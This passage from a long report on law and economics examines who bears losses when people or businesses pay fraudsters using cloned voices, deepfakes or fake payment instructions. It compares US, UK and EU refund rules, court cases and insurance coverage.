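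Banks do not always respect this distinction. Thoelcke cites a complaint report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, in which banks rejected fraud claims on the grounds that customers had supplied account numbers, PINs or text confirmations, or had actively taken part in the transaction. But giving a fraudster a PIN does not authorise a payment. Customers who don't know this may accept a refusal they could have challenged, as Grengs and Adams suspected happens with forged cheques.

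In 2024, Democrats in Congress introduced the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would have changed the definition to extend the EFTA's protection to payments that a fraudster induces the consumer to make. It would also have let the sending bank share the loss with the receiving bank. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and in September 2026 Thoelcke wrote that a loss from a cloned voice "lands on the account holder".

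### New York's case against Citibank

American courts have usually applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to wire transfers, rather than the EFTA, even when a thief sends them. According to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire* (2025), the main questions are then whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and whether it followed them in good faith. If it did both, the customer can bear the loss from a wire they knew nothing about. The EFTA would be much better for the customer, because it limits their loss however good the bank's procedures were.

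New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) over wires that thieves had sent from consumers' accounts. Citibank argued that Congress had exempted wire transfers from the Act. In January 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken refused to dismiss all of the EFTA claims. According to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers*, he ruled that the Act applies to some parts of a consumer's wire. Roughly, the exemption covers the movement of money between banks, but not the earlier step in which the bank takes the money from the consumer's account.

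Citibank appealed to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. The American Bankers Association filed a brief supporting the bank, summarised in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025). Perera (2026) reported in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* that the judges at the 6 April 2026 hearing seemed receptive to Citibank's argument that the exemption covers the whole wire. The case was still undecided on 4 May 2026, when Cozen O'Connor published *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire* (2026).

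Even if New York wins, the father will not benefit. The attorney general described the January ruling as being about unauthorised wires, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Judge Rules New York Lawsuit Against Citibank Can Proceed*. The case matters more to a customer whose face a criminal imitates to get past a banking app's security check. If the criminal then wires $9,000 out of the account, the customer would bear $50 of the loss under the EFTA but might bear all of it under Article 4A.

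### United Kingdom: Philipp v Barclays

English courts also start from the customer's instruction. In 2018, fraudsters posing as investigators convinced Mrs Philipp and her husband that they had to move their savings to keep the money safe. She told Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She sued the bank, arguing that it should have recognised the signs of fraud and held back the payments.

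English law already had a duty that looked similar. If a bank has reason to believe that a company director ordering a payment is stealing the company's money, it must make inquiries before it pays. The Court of Appeal thought this duty could also protect a customer who was herself deceived.

In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A director has no authority to steal from the company, so a director's dishonest instruction may not be the company's. Mrs Philipp, however, gave a clear instruction herself. The fraudsters had deceived her about why she was making the payments, but she knew what she was telling the bank to do. A bank's basic duty is to carry out such an instruction promptly, whether or not it is wise. The court let her pursue only the argument that Barclays should have acted faster to recall the money. It left the wider question of refunds to regulators,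 the government and Parliament.

On this reasoning, the father would bear the whole £9,000. But about two weeks before the judgment, Parliament passed an act requiring the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make payment firms refund victims of authorised payment fraud.

### How the British refund works

The refund rules have applied since 7 October 2024. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the father should report the fraud to his bank promptly, and the bank can reject a claim that arrives more than 13 months after the last payment. The bank has two hours to notify the receiving bank and normally five business days to refund him. It can pause this period while it waits for information, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day.

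The father's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so he gets back at least £8,900. His bank can then claim half of that, £4,450, from the receiving bank. Even if his bank refunds the full £9,000, the receiving bank owes only £4,450.

The regulator acknowledges that neither bank can reliably detect every fraud. It makes the receiving bank pay half because that bank provides the account the fraudster uses and should have a financial reason to look for such accounts. This partly addresses Gillette and Walt's concern about making one party bear the whole loss.

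The excess is meant to limit moral hazard. Suppose again that calling the daughter takes £2 worth of the father's time. If he bears the whole £9,000 loss, the call is worth making when more than one such request in 4,500 is fake. If he bears only £100, it is worth making when more than one in 50 is, so he has much less incentive to check. This calculation assumes that he thinks about the refund when deciding whether to pay, which is unlikely if he believes his daughter is in trouble.

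A bank can refuse to pay if the customer committed first-party fraud or was grossly negligent. The regulator limits gross negligence to serious failures to meet four requirements. Customers must:

- pay attention to specific warnings from their bank or a national authority
- report the fraud promptly
- answer the bank's reasonable requests for information
- agree to a police report, or make one, if the bank asks.

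The bank has to prove that the customer failed to do one of these things and showed a "significant degree of carelessness". A warning counts only if it clearly assesses how likely this particular payment is to be a scam, so a general message about scams on the payment screen is not enough. Suppose the bank holds the father's transfer, and an employee tells him that it is very probably a voice-clone scam and that he should call his daughter first. If he insists on paying without calling her, the bank has grounds to argue that he was grossly negligent. But if nobody warned him, the bank cannot refuse a refund just because he didn't think of calling her.

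The bank may not apply the excess or the gross-negligence exception to a vulnerable customer, meaning someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. The bank must examine how far those circumstances led to the fraud, so illness or old age does not automatically qualify a customer. Vulnerability can also be temporary, so the father's panic might count. But the call itself caused his panic, and if that were enough, nearly everyone who falls for this kind of scam would qualify as vulnerable.

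### What the British refund leaves out

The largest refund a bank must pay is £85,000 per claim, even to a vulnerable customer. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) originally announced a limit of £415,000. It lowered this after a consultation, and its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) mentions concerns that large refunds might threaten payment firms' solvency.

The regulator expected the £85,000 limit to fully cover 99.8% of cases but only 90% of losses by value. The British scheme limits the customer's share of losses up to £85,000, as Cooter and Rubin recommended, but above that it limits the banks' share instead. A customer who loses £300,000 has to bear at least £215,000.

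Whether the father is reimbursed also depends on how he pays. The scheme covers payments between UK accounts through Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers, and CHAPS, which people use for large ones such as house purchases. He bears the whole loss if he hands £9,000 in cash to a courier, sends it to an account in Spain, or moves it to his own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and pays the fraudster from there. The scheme would still not help Mrs Philipp, because her money went abroad.

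Individuals, charities and very small businesses can claim. A customer who paid a genuine supplier and received faulty goods cannot, because that is an ordinary dispute with the supplier. Payments for unlawful purposes and accounts at credit unions are also excluded. A customer who disagrees with the bank's decision can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which costs far less than the kind of lawsuit Mrs Philipp had to bring.

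### European Union: whom the caller impersonates

Under the EU's current payments directive, adopted in 2015, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment. The customer can bear up to €50 of the loss if a criminal used a stolen card or code, or all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. The directive does not give a similar right to a customer who was deceived into authorising a payment, so the father bears his €9,000 loss.

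The EU plans to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in April, extends refunds to more frauds, but not all. In it, the EU's legislators explain that they no longer consider it possible to refund only unauthorised payments, because fraudsters have blurred the difference between these and authorised ones. But they think that refunding every fraud would be disproportionately expensive for payment firms and might make customers less careful.

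Their compromise, in Article 59, entitles consumers to a refund if they authorise a payment because someone impersonated their bank or other payment provider. The fraudster must have used a channel that appears to belong to the provider, such as its phone number, email address, website or app. The consumer must notify the provider and report the fraud to the police without undue delay. The provider then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal, and it must prove any fraud or gross negligence by the consumer.

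This right does not cover a caller who impersonates a daughter, an employer, a police officer or another bank. It might not cover every caller who claims to be from the father's bank either. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes the fraud simply as a scammer pretending to work for the provider and tricking the customer into approving a payment. But the article also requires the scammer to use the provider's channels. If a fraudster clones the voice of the father's bank adviser and calls from an unknown mobile number, the bank could argue that the refund right does not apply.

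The EU right is more generous for the fraud it covers because, unlike the British one, it has no excess and no maximum. An EU customer who loses €300,000 to a call that fakes the bank's number could recover all of it. The British right gives more protection against a fraudster who poses as the customer's daughter.

### When the bank should have stopped the payment

Article 65 of the new regulation may also protect the father. It requires his bank to suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank has such reasons and doesn't suspend the payment, the father bears none of the loss unless he acted fraudulently. The bank has to prove that it complied. The article applies no matter whom the caller impersonated, and it contains no exception for gross negligence.

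Suppose the bank's software detects that the father has never sent more than €500 to a new recipient and that the receiving account has appeared in two earlier fraud reports. If the bank lets the €9,000 through anyway, it will probably have to refund him. If the only evidence is that the payment is somewhat unusual, it is much less clear whether the bank must refund him. Most alerts are false when fraud is rare, so banks would have to suspend huge numbers of genuine payments if every alert counted as a justified reason. But the rule would rarely help anyone if it applied only when fraud was nearly certain. Courts and regulators will have to decide how strong the evidence must be.

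The regulation would also slow some payments. Customers could set spending limits, and an increase requested remotely would normally take effect only after four hours. If the father's limit were €2,000, he could not send €9,000 as soon as he hung up. Jagtiani and colleagues report that deepfake frauds often finish in under 90 minutes, so four hours might give him time to reach his daughter. He could have opted out of the delay beforehand, but opting out during the scam would also take four hours.

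None of this is law yet. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the Parliament's economic committee approved the deal on 5 May 2026. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, with the Parliament's second reading, signature and publication still to come. Finologee, which sells software to banks, expects the regulation to enter into force 20 days after publication and most of it to apply 21 months later. If the regulation is published in early 2027, consumers will be able to rely on the new refund right from around the end of 2028.

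### Did the father authorise the payment?

Meda (2024), in *Consumers or financial institutions*, describes two reasons that most financial institutions give for refusing to refund deceived customers: the transfers were voluntary, and refunds could end up rewarding first-party fraud. *Philipp v Barclays* supports the first reason as a matter of law. The father told the bank whom to pay and how much, and the bank, which never heard the call, did exactly that. If his mistake about the voice cancelled the instruction, banks could not safely carry out any instruction without asking customers why they were paying.

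The opposing argument is that choosing to pay means little if a criminal controls everything the customer believes about the payment. The Council's text comes close to this view. It says that deception can affect the "integrity of the consent", and that courts should consider the circumstances of that consent when deciding whether a payment was authorised. A lawyer could use this to argue that the father never validly authorised his €9,000 transfer.

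That argument would probably fail. Article 59 describes payments to a fake bank as authorised and then creates a special refund for them. If deception were enough to make a payment unauthorised, Article 59 would be unnecessary. Limiting it to bank impersonation would also be odd if victims of every other deception already had a right to a refund.

Even if the father authorised the payment, the law need not leave him with the loss. British law treats the payment as authorised but still makes the banks refund it. The American bill would have reached a similar result by changing the definition of an unauthorised payment. The bank did nothing wrong by following a voluntary instruction, but a legislature can still make it pay for a loss that it is well placed to reduce. American banks already pay when they miss a forged signature, even if they were not careless.

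When Britain's Payment Systems Regulator consulted on mandatory refunds, consumer groups argued that refunds would give firms more reason to prevent fraud. Many firms replied that customers would take less care, especially if only gross negligence could cost them a refund (*Fighting authorised push payment fraud*, 2023). Both effects are plausible, and estimating their size requires evidence from the schemes that have tried mandatory refunds.

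Banks also object that other companies help to cause these losses. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, has complained that the scheme puts all the liability on payment firms and ignores the platforms that fraudsters use, according to Foot Anstey's *PSR publishes APP scams Reimbursement Policy Statement*. Lui and Miglionico (2026), in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, agree that the existing rules leave a gap and propose sharing liability among several of the parties involved. This objection supports dividing the loss differently, but it doesn't support leaving all of it with the father.

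### Whether it matters how convincing the fake was

In the United States, who bears the father's loss depends on who initiated the transfer, not on how convincing the cloned voice was. He initiated it, so he bears the loss. If the caller had used his codes to make the transfer, the bank would bear nearly all of it. Under the counterfeit-note rule, the quality of the fake doesn't affect who bears the loss either.

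The British scheme covers authorised payment fraud whatever method the fraudster used, so the father does not have to prove that the voice was artificial or convincing. That would be hard to prove, since he probably didn't record the call. The quality of the clone could still matter if he ignored a specific warning, because trusting a perfect imitation of his daughter over a stranger at the bank is easier to excuse than trusting an obvious fake.

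The EU's new text comes closest to taking the fake itself into account. A bank or court deciding whether a customer was grossly negligent should consider the "innovativeness and complexity of the fraud", whether the customer has fallen for the same trick before, what warnings the bank gave, and any known characteristics that made the customer an easier target. A convincing deepfake should therefore help a customer who would otherwise look very careless.

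But gross negligence matters only if the customer has a refund right to lose. Suppose one fraudster sends a father a clumsy email from an address that appears to belong to his bank, and another deceives him with a perfect clone of his daughter's voice. Article 59 lets him claim a refund for the first fraud, although the bank may argue that he was grossly negligent to believe the email. It does not cover the second. He could recover that loss only under Article 65, which depends on what his bank knew about the payment, and the bank did not hear the cloned voice.

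## Who bears the loss when a business acts on a fake instruction or document

Most companies cannot use the refund rules that protect consumers. The American limits and the planned EU refund apply only to consumers, and the British scheme excludes all businesses except very small ones. A larger company that sends money to a fraudster is in much the same position as the shop with the fake €50 note. It bears the loss unless it can recover the money or make its bank, its supplier or an insurer pay.

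### Fideuram and Arup

*La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026), which draws on reporting by Corriere della Sera, describes a fraud against the Italian private bank Fideuram. In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then the bank's chairman, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent transfers for a deal abroad and claimed that, for technical reasons, they had to go through Fideuram's treasury. The fraudsters then called Molesini using the cloned voice of a lawyer he knew, the head of an international law firm's Italian office, and emailed the account details in the firm's name. On Molesini's instructions, the finance director sent about €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

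The request was less strange than it sounds, because nearly €100 million is a normal amount for this kind of deal and Fideuram manages €450 billion (Il Post, *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram*, 2026).

Reports differ on how much money Fideuram lost for good. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that about €53 million was recovered and €36 million was still missing, a total of only €89 million. According to il Giornale, a Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, an Italian judge had another €13 million seized in Portugal, and at least €36 million had already gone into cryptocurrencies. A headline from the news agency ANSA puts the fraud at €39.5 million.

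Fideuram bears whatever it cannot recover. Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026) carries a report from the newspaper La Verità that the bank's accounts for the first half of 2026 include an exceptional charge of €38 million, up from zero a year earlier. La Verità links the charge to the fraud, and the amount is consistent with that. Fideuram declined to comment on the case to Reuters. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. He is not under investigation, and the bank has apparently taken no action against him.

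The fraudsters were behind all the contacts that seemed to confirm the request. The real lawyer knew nothing about the deal, so calling him on a number Fideuram already had would have exposed the fraud. The finance director could have been a second check, but a second person adds little protection if they rely on the first person's word. Fideuram's internal controls detected the irregular transfers only after the money had left, but the bank recovered more than half of it by acting quickly.

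The engineering firm Arup lost money in a similar way in Hong Kong in 2024. An employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but a fake video call reassured him. He then made 15 transfers totalling nearly $25 million to five local accounts, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Fraud and Institutional Liability in the Age of Deepfakes* (2026). Checking the request through a separate channel at any point before the last transfer would have saved some of the money. Because Arup's employee made the payments, Arup bore the loss by default.

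### When a bank must refund a company's wire transfer

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wire transfers and most other electronic payments that one company sends to another. The first question under Article 4A is whether the company authorised the payment. An order from an employee with the power to make payments binds the company, even if a fraudster deceived the employee. So Arup could not have claimed its $25 million from an American bank merely because the people on the video call were fake.

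Suppose instead that a hacker steals an employee's password and orders a $400,000 wire. The company did not authorise this payment, so its bank would normally have to refund it. But under sections 4A-202 and 4A-203, the bank can treat the order as the company's if:

- the bank and the company had agreed on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a separate device
- the procedure was commercially reasonable
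- the bank followed it and acted in good faith.

The company can still get a refund if it proves that the hacker did not get in through the company's staff, systems or information. That is hard to prove if the hacker used an employee's password.

A court deciding whether a procedure was commercially reasonable looks at the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. A company that turns down a reasonable procedure for a more convenient one may bear the loss. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a thief wired $440,000 out of a Missouri title company's account. The bank had offered to require a second employee's approval for every wire, but the company had declined, and a federal appeals court left it with the loss. Two years earlier, in *Patco v. People's United Bank*, another appeals court ruled against a bank that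 had neither reviewed a series of payments its software rated as very risky nor warned the customer about them.

Voice cloning could affect which security checks count as reasonable. A bank might confirm large wires by phoning the finance director, whose voice its staff know. If a fraudster diverts the call and answers with a cloned voice, the bank has followed the agreed procedure. But listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time, so a court might decide that recognising a voice is no longer a reasonable way to protect a large payment.

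### Studco and the name that did not match

Banks can also miss a fraud because they process payments by account number and ignore the name. Studco, a metal fabricator in New York state, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years when, in October 2018, it received an email with new bank details for Olympic. FindLaw's copy of *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, a decision by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, lists several signs that the email was fake. It came from Olysteel.net instead of Olysteel.com and contained obvious mistakes. The new account was at 1st Advantage, a local credit union in Virginia, although Olympic was based in Ohio. Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 without checking with Olympic, and later had to pay Olympic again.

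The account belonged to a longtime customer of the credit union, and the fraudsters had deceived her too. She had answered a job advertisement and believed she was handling payments for estate agents. Studco's payment orders gave Olympic's name but her account number.

The credit union's software recorded a warning about the mismatch for every payment. But it generated hundreds or thousands of warnings a day, some for differences as small as a missing initial, and nobody routinely read them.

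Under section 4A-207, a bank that receives such an order may rely on the account number unless it knows that the name belongs to someone else. The trial judge held that 1st Advantage would have known if it had exercised due diligence, and ordered it to pay Studco the full amount. In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that only actual knowledge counts and that the bank has no duty to look for mismatches.

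The court defended the rule partly by arguing that automated payments would become slow and expensive if staff had to examine every discrepancy. It also cited the Code's official comment that it is fair to leave the loss with the company that dealt with the fraudster, because that company need not have used an account number it wasn't sure of. Studco could have avoided the loss by phoning its supplier, which it had known for nine years.

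But the credit union might have avoided the loss easily too. Software could probably distinguish a trivial mismatch, such as a different initial, from a serious one, such as "Olympic Steel Inc" and the name of a private individual. Section 4A-207 gives a bank little reason to check, because a bank that reads the warnings and misjudges one could be liable, while a bank where nobody reads them has no actual knowledge of the mismatch and is not liable.

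Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. On 25 October, after two payments had arrived, the account holder's attempts to send money overseas triggered a sanctions alert, and the credit union's compliance manager began to investigate her account. The credit union then accepted two more payments from Studco, worth over $150,000. Wynn thought a court could infer that an employee had learned of the mismatch by then, but he concluded that Studco could claim only against its own bank, JPMorgan Chase, which would then have to claim against 1st Advantage.

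Studco (2025) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the decision conflicted with rulings by another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. The Supreme Court declined on 6 October 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025). A name check before the first payment could have shown Studco the mismatch in time to call Olympic.

### An invoice paid to the wrong account

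If the bank does not have to pay, the buyer and the supplier may argue about which of them bears the loss, since the supplier has delivered the goods without being paid and the buyer has already paid a fraudster. Under *Markle v. Hatfield*, a debtor who hands over something worthless still owes the debt, which suggests that the buyer should pay again. But the supplier may have helped to cause the loss, for example by letting a hacker into its email account, whereas Hatfield had done nothing like that when he accepted the counterfeit note.

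To decide who bears the loss from a fake instruction, American courts have borrowed from the impostor rule for cheques. Suppose someone poses as your supplier, persuades you to write a $10,000 cheque made out to the supplier, then signs the supplier's name on the back and deposits it. If a thief had stolen the cheque and forged that signature, the bank that accepted it would usually bear the loss. Under section 3-404 of the Uniform Commercial Code, you bear it instead, because you dealt with the impostor. If a bank's lack of ordinary care contributed substantially to the loss, you can recover a corresponding share from that bank.

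The original rule mainly settles disputes between the person who wrote the cheque and the banks that handled it. Courts have extended it to disputes between buyers and suppliers, including those over wire transfers, which section 3-404 does not formally cover. They take from it the idea that the careless party should bear the loss, and often ask which of the two was better placed to prevent the fraud.

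### Twenty Ford Explorers

In 2015 an Ohio car dealer, Beau Townsend Ford, sold twenty Ford Explorers to Don Hinds Ford, a dealer in Indiana, for $736,225. A hacker intercepted the payment, as Judge Siler (2018) explains in *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford*. The hacker had broken into the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager and set it to divert every message from Don Hinds. He could then read the messages, pass on harmless ones and answer the rest from the manager's real address.

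Don Hinds offered to pay by cheque, as it usually did. The hacker, writing as the manager, asked for a wire transfer instead, citing "tax related procedures". The account for the transfer was in Texas and belonged to a logistics company that supposedly did business as Beau Townsend Ford. Don Hinds wired the money in three instalments. After each one, it sent a confirmation and received a reply that the money had arrived. Don Hinds's drivers collected the cars in the meantime.

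A third dealer was about to buy six more Explorers for roughly $220,000. It received similar instructions, became suspicious and contacted Beau Townsend, which had not sent them.

The trial judge thought both sides had been negligent, Beau Townsend for not having a more secure email system and Don Hinds for not confirming the request. Even so, the judge ordered Don Hinds to pay the full price again, because Beau Townsend had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed without deciding who should bear the loss, and sent the case back for the trial court to determine how far each side was to blame.

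Siler relied partly on two earlier cases with opposite results. In *Arrow Truck*, hackers broke into both sides' email accounts and sent the buyer of twelve trucks new payment instructions. Neither side was careless with its email, but the buyer bore the $570,000 loss because the instructions differed from all the previous ones and it did not ask why. In *Bile v. RREMC*, which concerned a $63,000 legal settlement, the person owed the money bore the loss because his lawyer knew someone was trying to divert the payment and did not warn the other side.

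### Why the payer usually loses

A California appeals court took up the same test in 2025 in *Thomas v. Corbyn*. A restaurant company and two employees had agreed to pay Brian Thomas $475,000 to settle an injury claim. An impostor posing as an administrator at Thomas's law firm emailed the defendants' lawyer and asked for payment by wire instead of cheque. WSHB's *Misrouted Money, Real Consequences* lists the warning signs. The email address was slightly wrong, the new instructions left out Thomas's name and the firm's client trust account, and the defence lawyer's call to the number in the email failed.

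Before the defendants' law firm paid, its accounting staff spoke to a "Head of Finance" whom the impostor had named in an email, according to Williams Mullen's *Email Payment Scams*. That conversation was no more independent a check than the calls Molesini and the Arup employee received.

The defendants had to pay Thomas the full $475,000, on top of what they had sent the impostor. They argued that someone must have hacked his lawyers' computers, but had no evidence. The court added that a party can be in the best position to prevent a fraud even if it was not negligent.

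In *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (Judge Bush, 2025), the supplier, Schultz, used a Yahoo email account for business, and its staff shared passwords. Its customer, Smyrna, received a fake email from Schultz's address and mailed two cheques totalling $267,658.50 to a new payee in Florida. The trial judge agreed that Schultz's email practices were unreasonable, but Smyrna bore the whole loss because nobody could prove whose system the fraudster had entered. The Sixth Circuit upheld this decision.

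Schultz's bookkeeper had received a similar fake email two months earlier, supposedly from Smyrna. She phoned Smyrna, which confirmed it was fake. Smyrna made no such call before sending its cheques, even though it knew by then that someone was impersonating it.

| Case | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Arrow Truck* (2015) | $570,000 | The buyer bore the loss |
| *Bile* (2016) | $63,000 | The person owed the money bore the loss |
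| *Beau Townsend* (2018) | $736,225 | The appeals court sent the case back for trial |
| *Thomas* (2025) | $475,000 | The payers bore the loss |
| *Schultz* (2025) | $267,658.50 | The payer bore the loss |

In practice this test tends to favour suppliers, because it is easy to prove that a buyer did not call but often impossible to prove how a fraudster got into an email conversation. A supplier with poor security can therefore escape liability even if it caused the loss. This gives it less reason to improve its security, which is the problem Gillette and Walt identified with putting the whole loss on one party.

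Still, a phone call is cheap compared with the amounts involved. If a call costs the buyer $10 in staff time and the next payment is $100,000, the call is worth making even if only one in 10,000 requests to change an account number is fake. The buyer in *Studco* could have noticed the strange email address and bad grammar, but AI makes bad grammar easy to avoid, and a hacker who controls the supplier's real email account doesn't need a strange address. The changed account number would still be there, and it should be enough to prompt a call.

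Courts also differ on whether to divide the loss. Suppose a buyer pays $100,000 to a fraudster, and the buyer is 70% to blame and the supplier 30%. Dividing the loss in proportion to blame, as section 3-404 does, would make the buyer bear $70,000. Andrews Myers' *Wire Fraud in Commercial Payments* describes a Texas decision, *Prosper Florida v. Spicy World*, that assigns the loss to whichever party was "most at fault". Under that approach, the buyer would presumably bear the whole $100,000. A small difference in blame can then decide who bears the entire loss, which gives both sides more reason to fight over blame in court.

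Courts are still working out who bears the loss when a business acts on fake payment instructions. On 21 April 2026, Ohio's Fourth District Court of Appeals decided *Yangtze v. Ohio Valley Trackwork*, a dispute between a railroad materials supplier and a longtime business partner over a wire sent on such instructions. The law firm Reminger believes it is the first Ohio appellate decision on how to allocate this kind of loss. The payment lawyers Harrison and Marshall, in *Business Email Compromise Fraud*, describe courts as split, but Stinson's *Dorsht Explores Evolving Payment Fraud Liability in Law360* (2026) describes a growing focus on who was best placed to recognise the fraud. A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in its contracts that new bank details are valid only after a call to a named person on a known number.

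### Businesses that give money or goods for a fake

Studco sent real money because of a fake instruction. A lender that accepts a forged payslip is closer to the shop with the fake €50 note, because it gives up something of value in exchange for something that may be worthless. The loss usually stays with the business that accepted the fake:

| Who accepts the fake | What the fake is | What they give for it | Who bears the loss by default |
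|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Payslips or bank statements | A loan | The lender |
| Insurer | Photographs of damage | A claim payment | The insurer |
| Retailer | Photographs of broken goods | A refund or replacement | The retailer, or a marketplace seller if the marketplace's terms make the seller pay |
| Property buyer in the United States | The seller's identity papers | The purchase price | The buyer |

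Nobody knows how much AI has added to these losses, partly because a lender may record a loan made on forged payslips as an ordinary unpaid debt. Published estimates also vary widely. National Law Review cites a survey in which about 26% of executives said their organisation had experienced a deepfake incident, and other research in which 92% of companies had lost money to a deepfake. The two figures are unlikely to describe the same population of companies.

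### Lenders shown forged payslips

Someone who borrows €15,000 using payslips that show twice their real salary still owes the money, just as a customer who paid with a fake note still owes the shop, and the lender knows whom to pursue. If the borrower used a stolen identity, the lender's claim against them is usually worthless. The person whose identity was stolen never agreed to the loan and owes nothing, though clearing their credit record may take months.

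A lender can spread such losses far more easily than the father can. If it makes 10,000 loans a year of €10,000 each and loses the full amount on 20 of them because of forged documents, it loses €200,000, or €20 per loan. It can recover this by charging slightly more interest. It can also pay for better checks. If confirming income directly with employers or the tax authority costs €5 per loan and catches 80% of the forgeries, the lender spends €50,000 to avoid €160,000 in losses.

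Leaving the loss with the lender encourages it to make such checks, which work even on forgeries that its own reviewers would miss. The main objection is that honest borrowers pay for the checks and may wait longer for a loan. People with irregular income may find it hardest to get confirmation from an employer, and the lender may turn them away.

Sometimes the lender sells the loan before anyone discovers the forgery. An American mortgage lender usually promises the investor who buys the loan that the borrower's information is accurate. If the payslips turn out to be forged, the investor can often make the lender buy the loan back. The loss then falls on the lender, which dealt with the borrower and could have checked the payslips. A Federal Reserve Bank similarly charges a fake $100 note back to the bank that deposited it.

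### Insurers and retailers sent photographs of damage

A person can now use an image generator to add a dent to a photo of their car and send the photo to their insurer. If the insurer believes it and pays €2,000, the insurer bears the loss at first, and its customers share it through higher premiums. Because the insurer knows who made the claim, it can demand the money back and cancel the policy if it discovers the fraud. A shop that accepts a counterfeit note usually doesn't know who handed it over.

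The insurer can send someone to look at the car instead of relying on the photograph alone. If an inspection costs €80 and always exposes a fake, inspecting these €2,000 claims saves money when more than 4% of them are false (€80/€2,000). Insurers can limit inspections to claims they find suspicious, while warning customers that they may inspect any claim.

When a customer sends a photo of a broken €40 lamp, many retailers refund the purchase without asking for the lamp back, because postage and handling can cost more than the goods are worth. This made more sense when convincing photos were harder to fake. If a return costs the retailer €6, demanding one becomes worthwhile when more than 15% of these claims are false, assuming that the returned lamp always shows whether the claim was false. Below that rate, the retailer saves money by accepting some fraud, or by asking for returns only from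 customers who make unusually many claims.

A refund for a fake photo rewards the forger directly, just as a refund for a fake banknote would. That is a strong argument for leaving the loss with the retailer instead of covering it from a common fund, because retailers decide how easy such refunds are to get. The argument is much weaker when a marketplace decides refunds itself and charges them to a small seller, who then bears the loss from a photo they had no chance to challenge.

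Stricter checks can also hurt honest customers. People in the experiment by Tan and colleagues wrongly flagged more than a third of the genuine photographs, so a suspicious photo is a better reason to inspect the car than to refuse the claim.

### Buying a house from an impostor

Someone with forged identity papers can sell another person's house. In the United States, a forged deed does not transfer ownership, so the real owner keeps the house. The buyer loses the purchase price unless they have title insurance, which generally covers forged deeds.

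English law can treat the buyer better if the Land Registry has recorded them as the new owner. The original owner can ask for the register to be corrected, but the state compensates an innocent buyer who loses the house as a result. It pays less if the buyer was partly to blame, and nothing if the buyer's carelessness caused the entire loss. The public body that accepted the forged papers therefore bears much of the loss, unlike a central bank that refuses a counterfeit note.

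If the registry detects the fraud before registering the sale, the buyer never gets registered title. In *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* (2018), a company paid £1.1 million for a London house to someone impersonating the owner. The Land Registry became suspicious and did not register the sale, but by then the money was gone. The trial judge found that the buyer's solicitors had not been negligent. The Court of Appeal still held both them and the impostor's solicitors liable for the money, because both firms had released it without a genuine sale.

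The impostor's solicitors could have done more to check his identity, since they never met him in person and relied on documents that another firm had certified. The buyer's solicitors had less opportunity to check, but their insurance could absorb a £1.1 million loss much more easily than the buyer could. The result makes sense as a way to spread the loss, but it doesn't put the loss on whoever could best have detected the forged papers. It also gives buyers' solicitors a reason to ask what identity checks the other side has made.

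### What insurance pays for

Companies can buy two main kinds of insurance against these losses. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, while cyber insurance mainly covers the cost of data breaches and ransomware and may include some cover for fraud. Under either kind, whether a loss is covered depends heavily on the exact wording of the policy.

Older disputes concerned "computer fraud" clauses. In one, someone posing by email as the president of Medidata, a software company, tricked its staff into wiring $4.8 million overseas. Medidata's insurer argued that the employees had caused the loss by making the transfer themselves. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in 2018. Covington's *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of Computer Fraud Coverage* (2018) quotes the court's view that the employees' actions did not "sever the causal relationship" between the fake emails and the loss.

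A week later, the Sixth Circuit reached a similar result for American Tooling, a manufacturer that had paid a fake supplier. The computer-fraud section of the manufacturer's crime policy covered the transfers, according to *Sixth Circuit Finds Insurer Obligated to Cover Loss from Fraudulent Email Scheme*. Martin (2018), in *Ernest Martin in Law360*, puts the loss at over $800,000.

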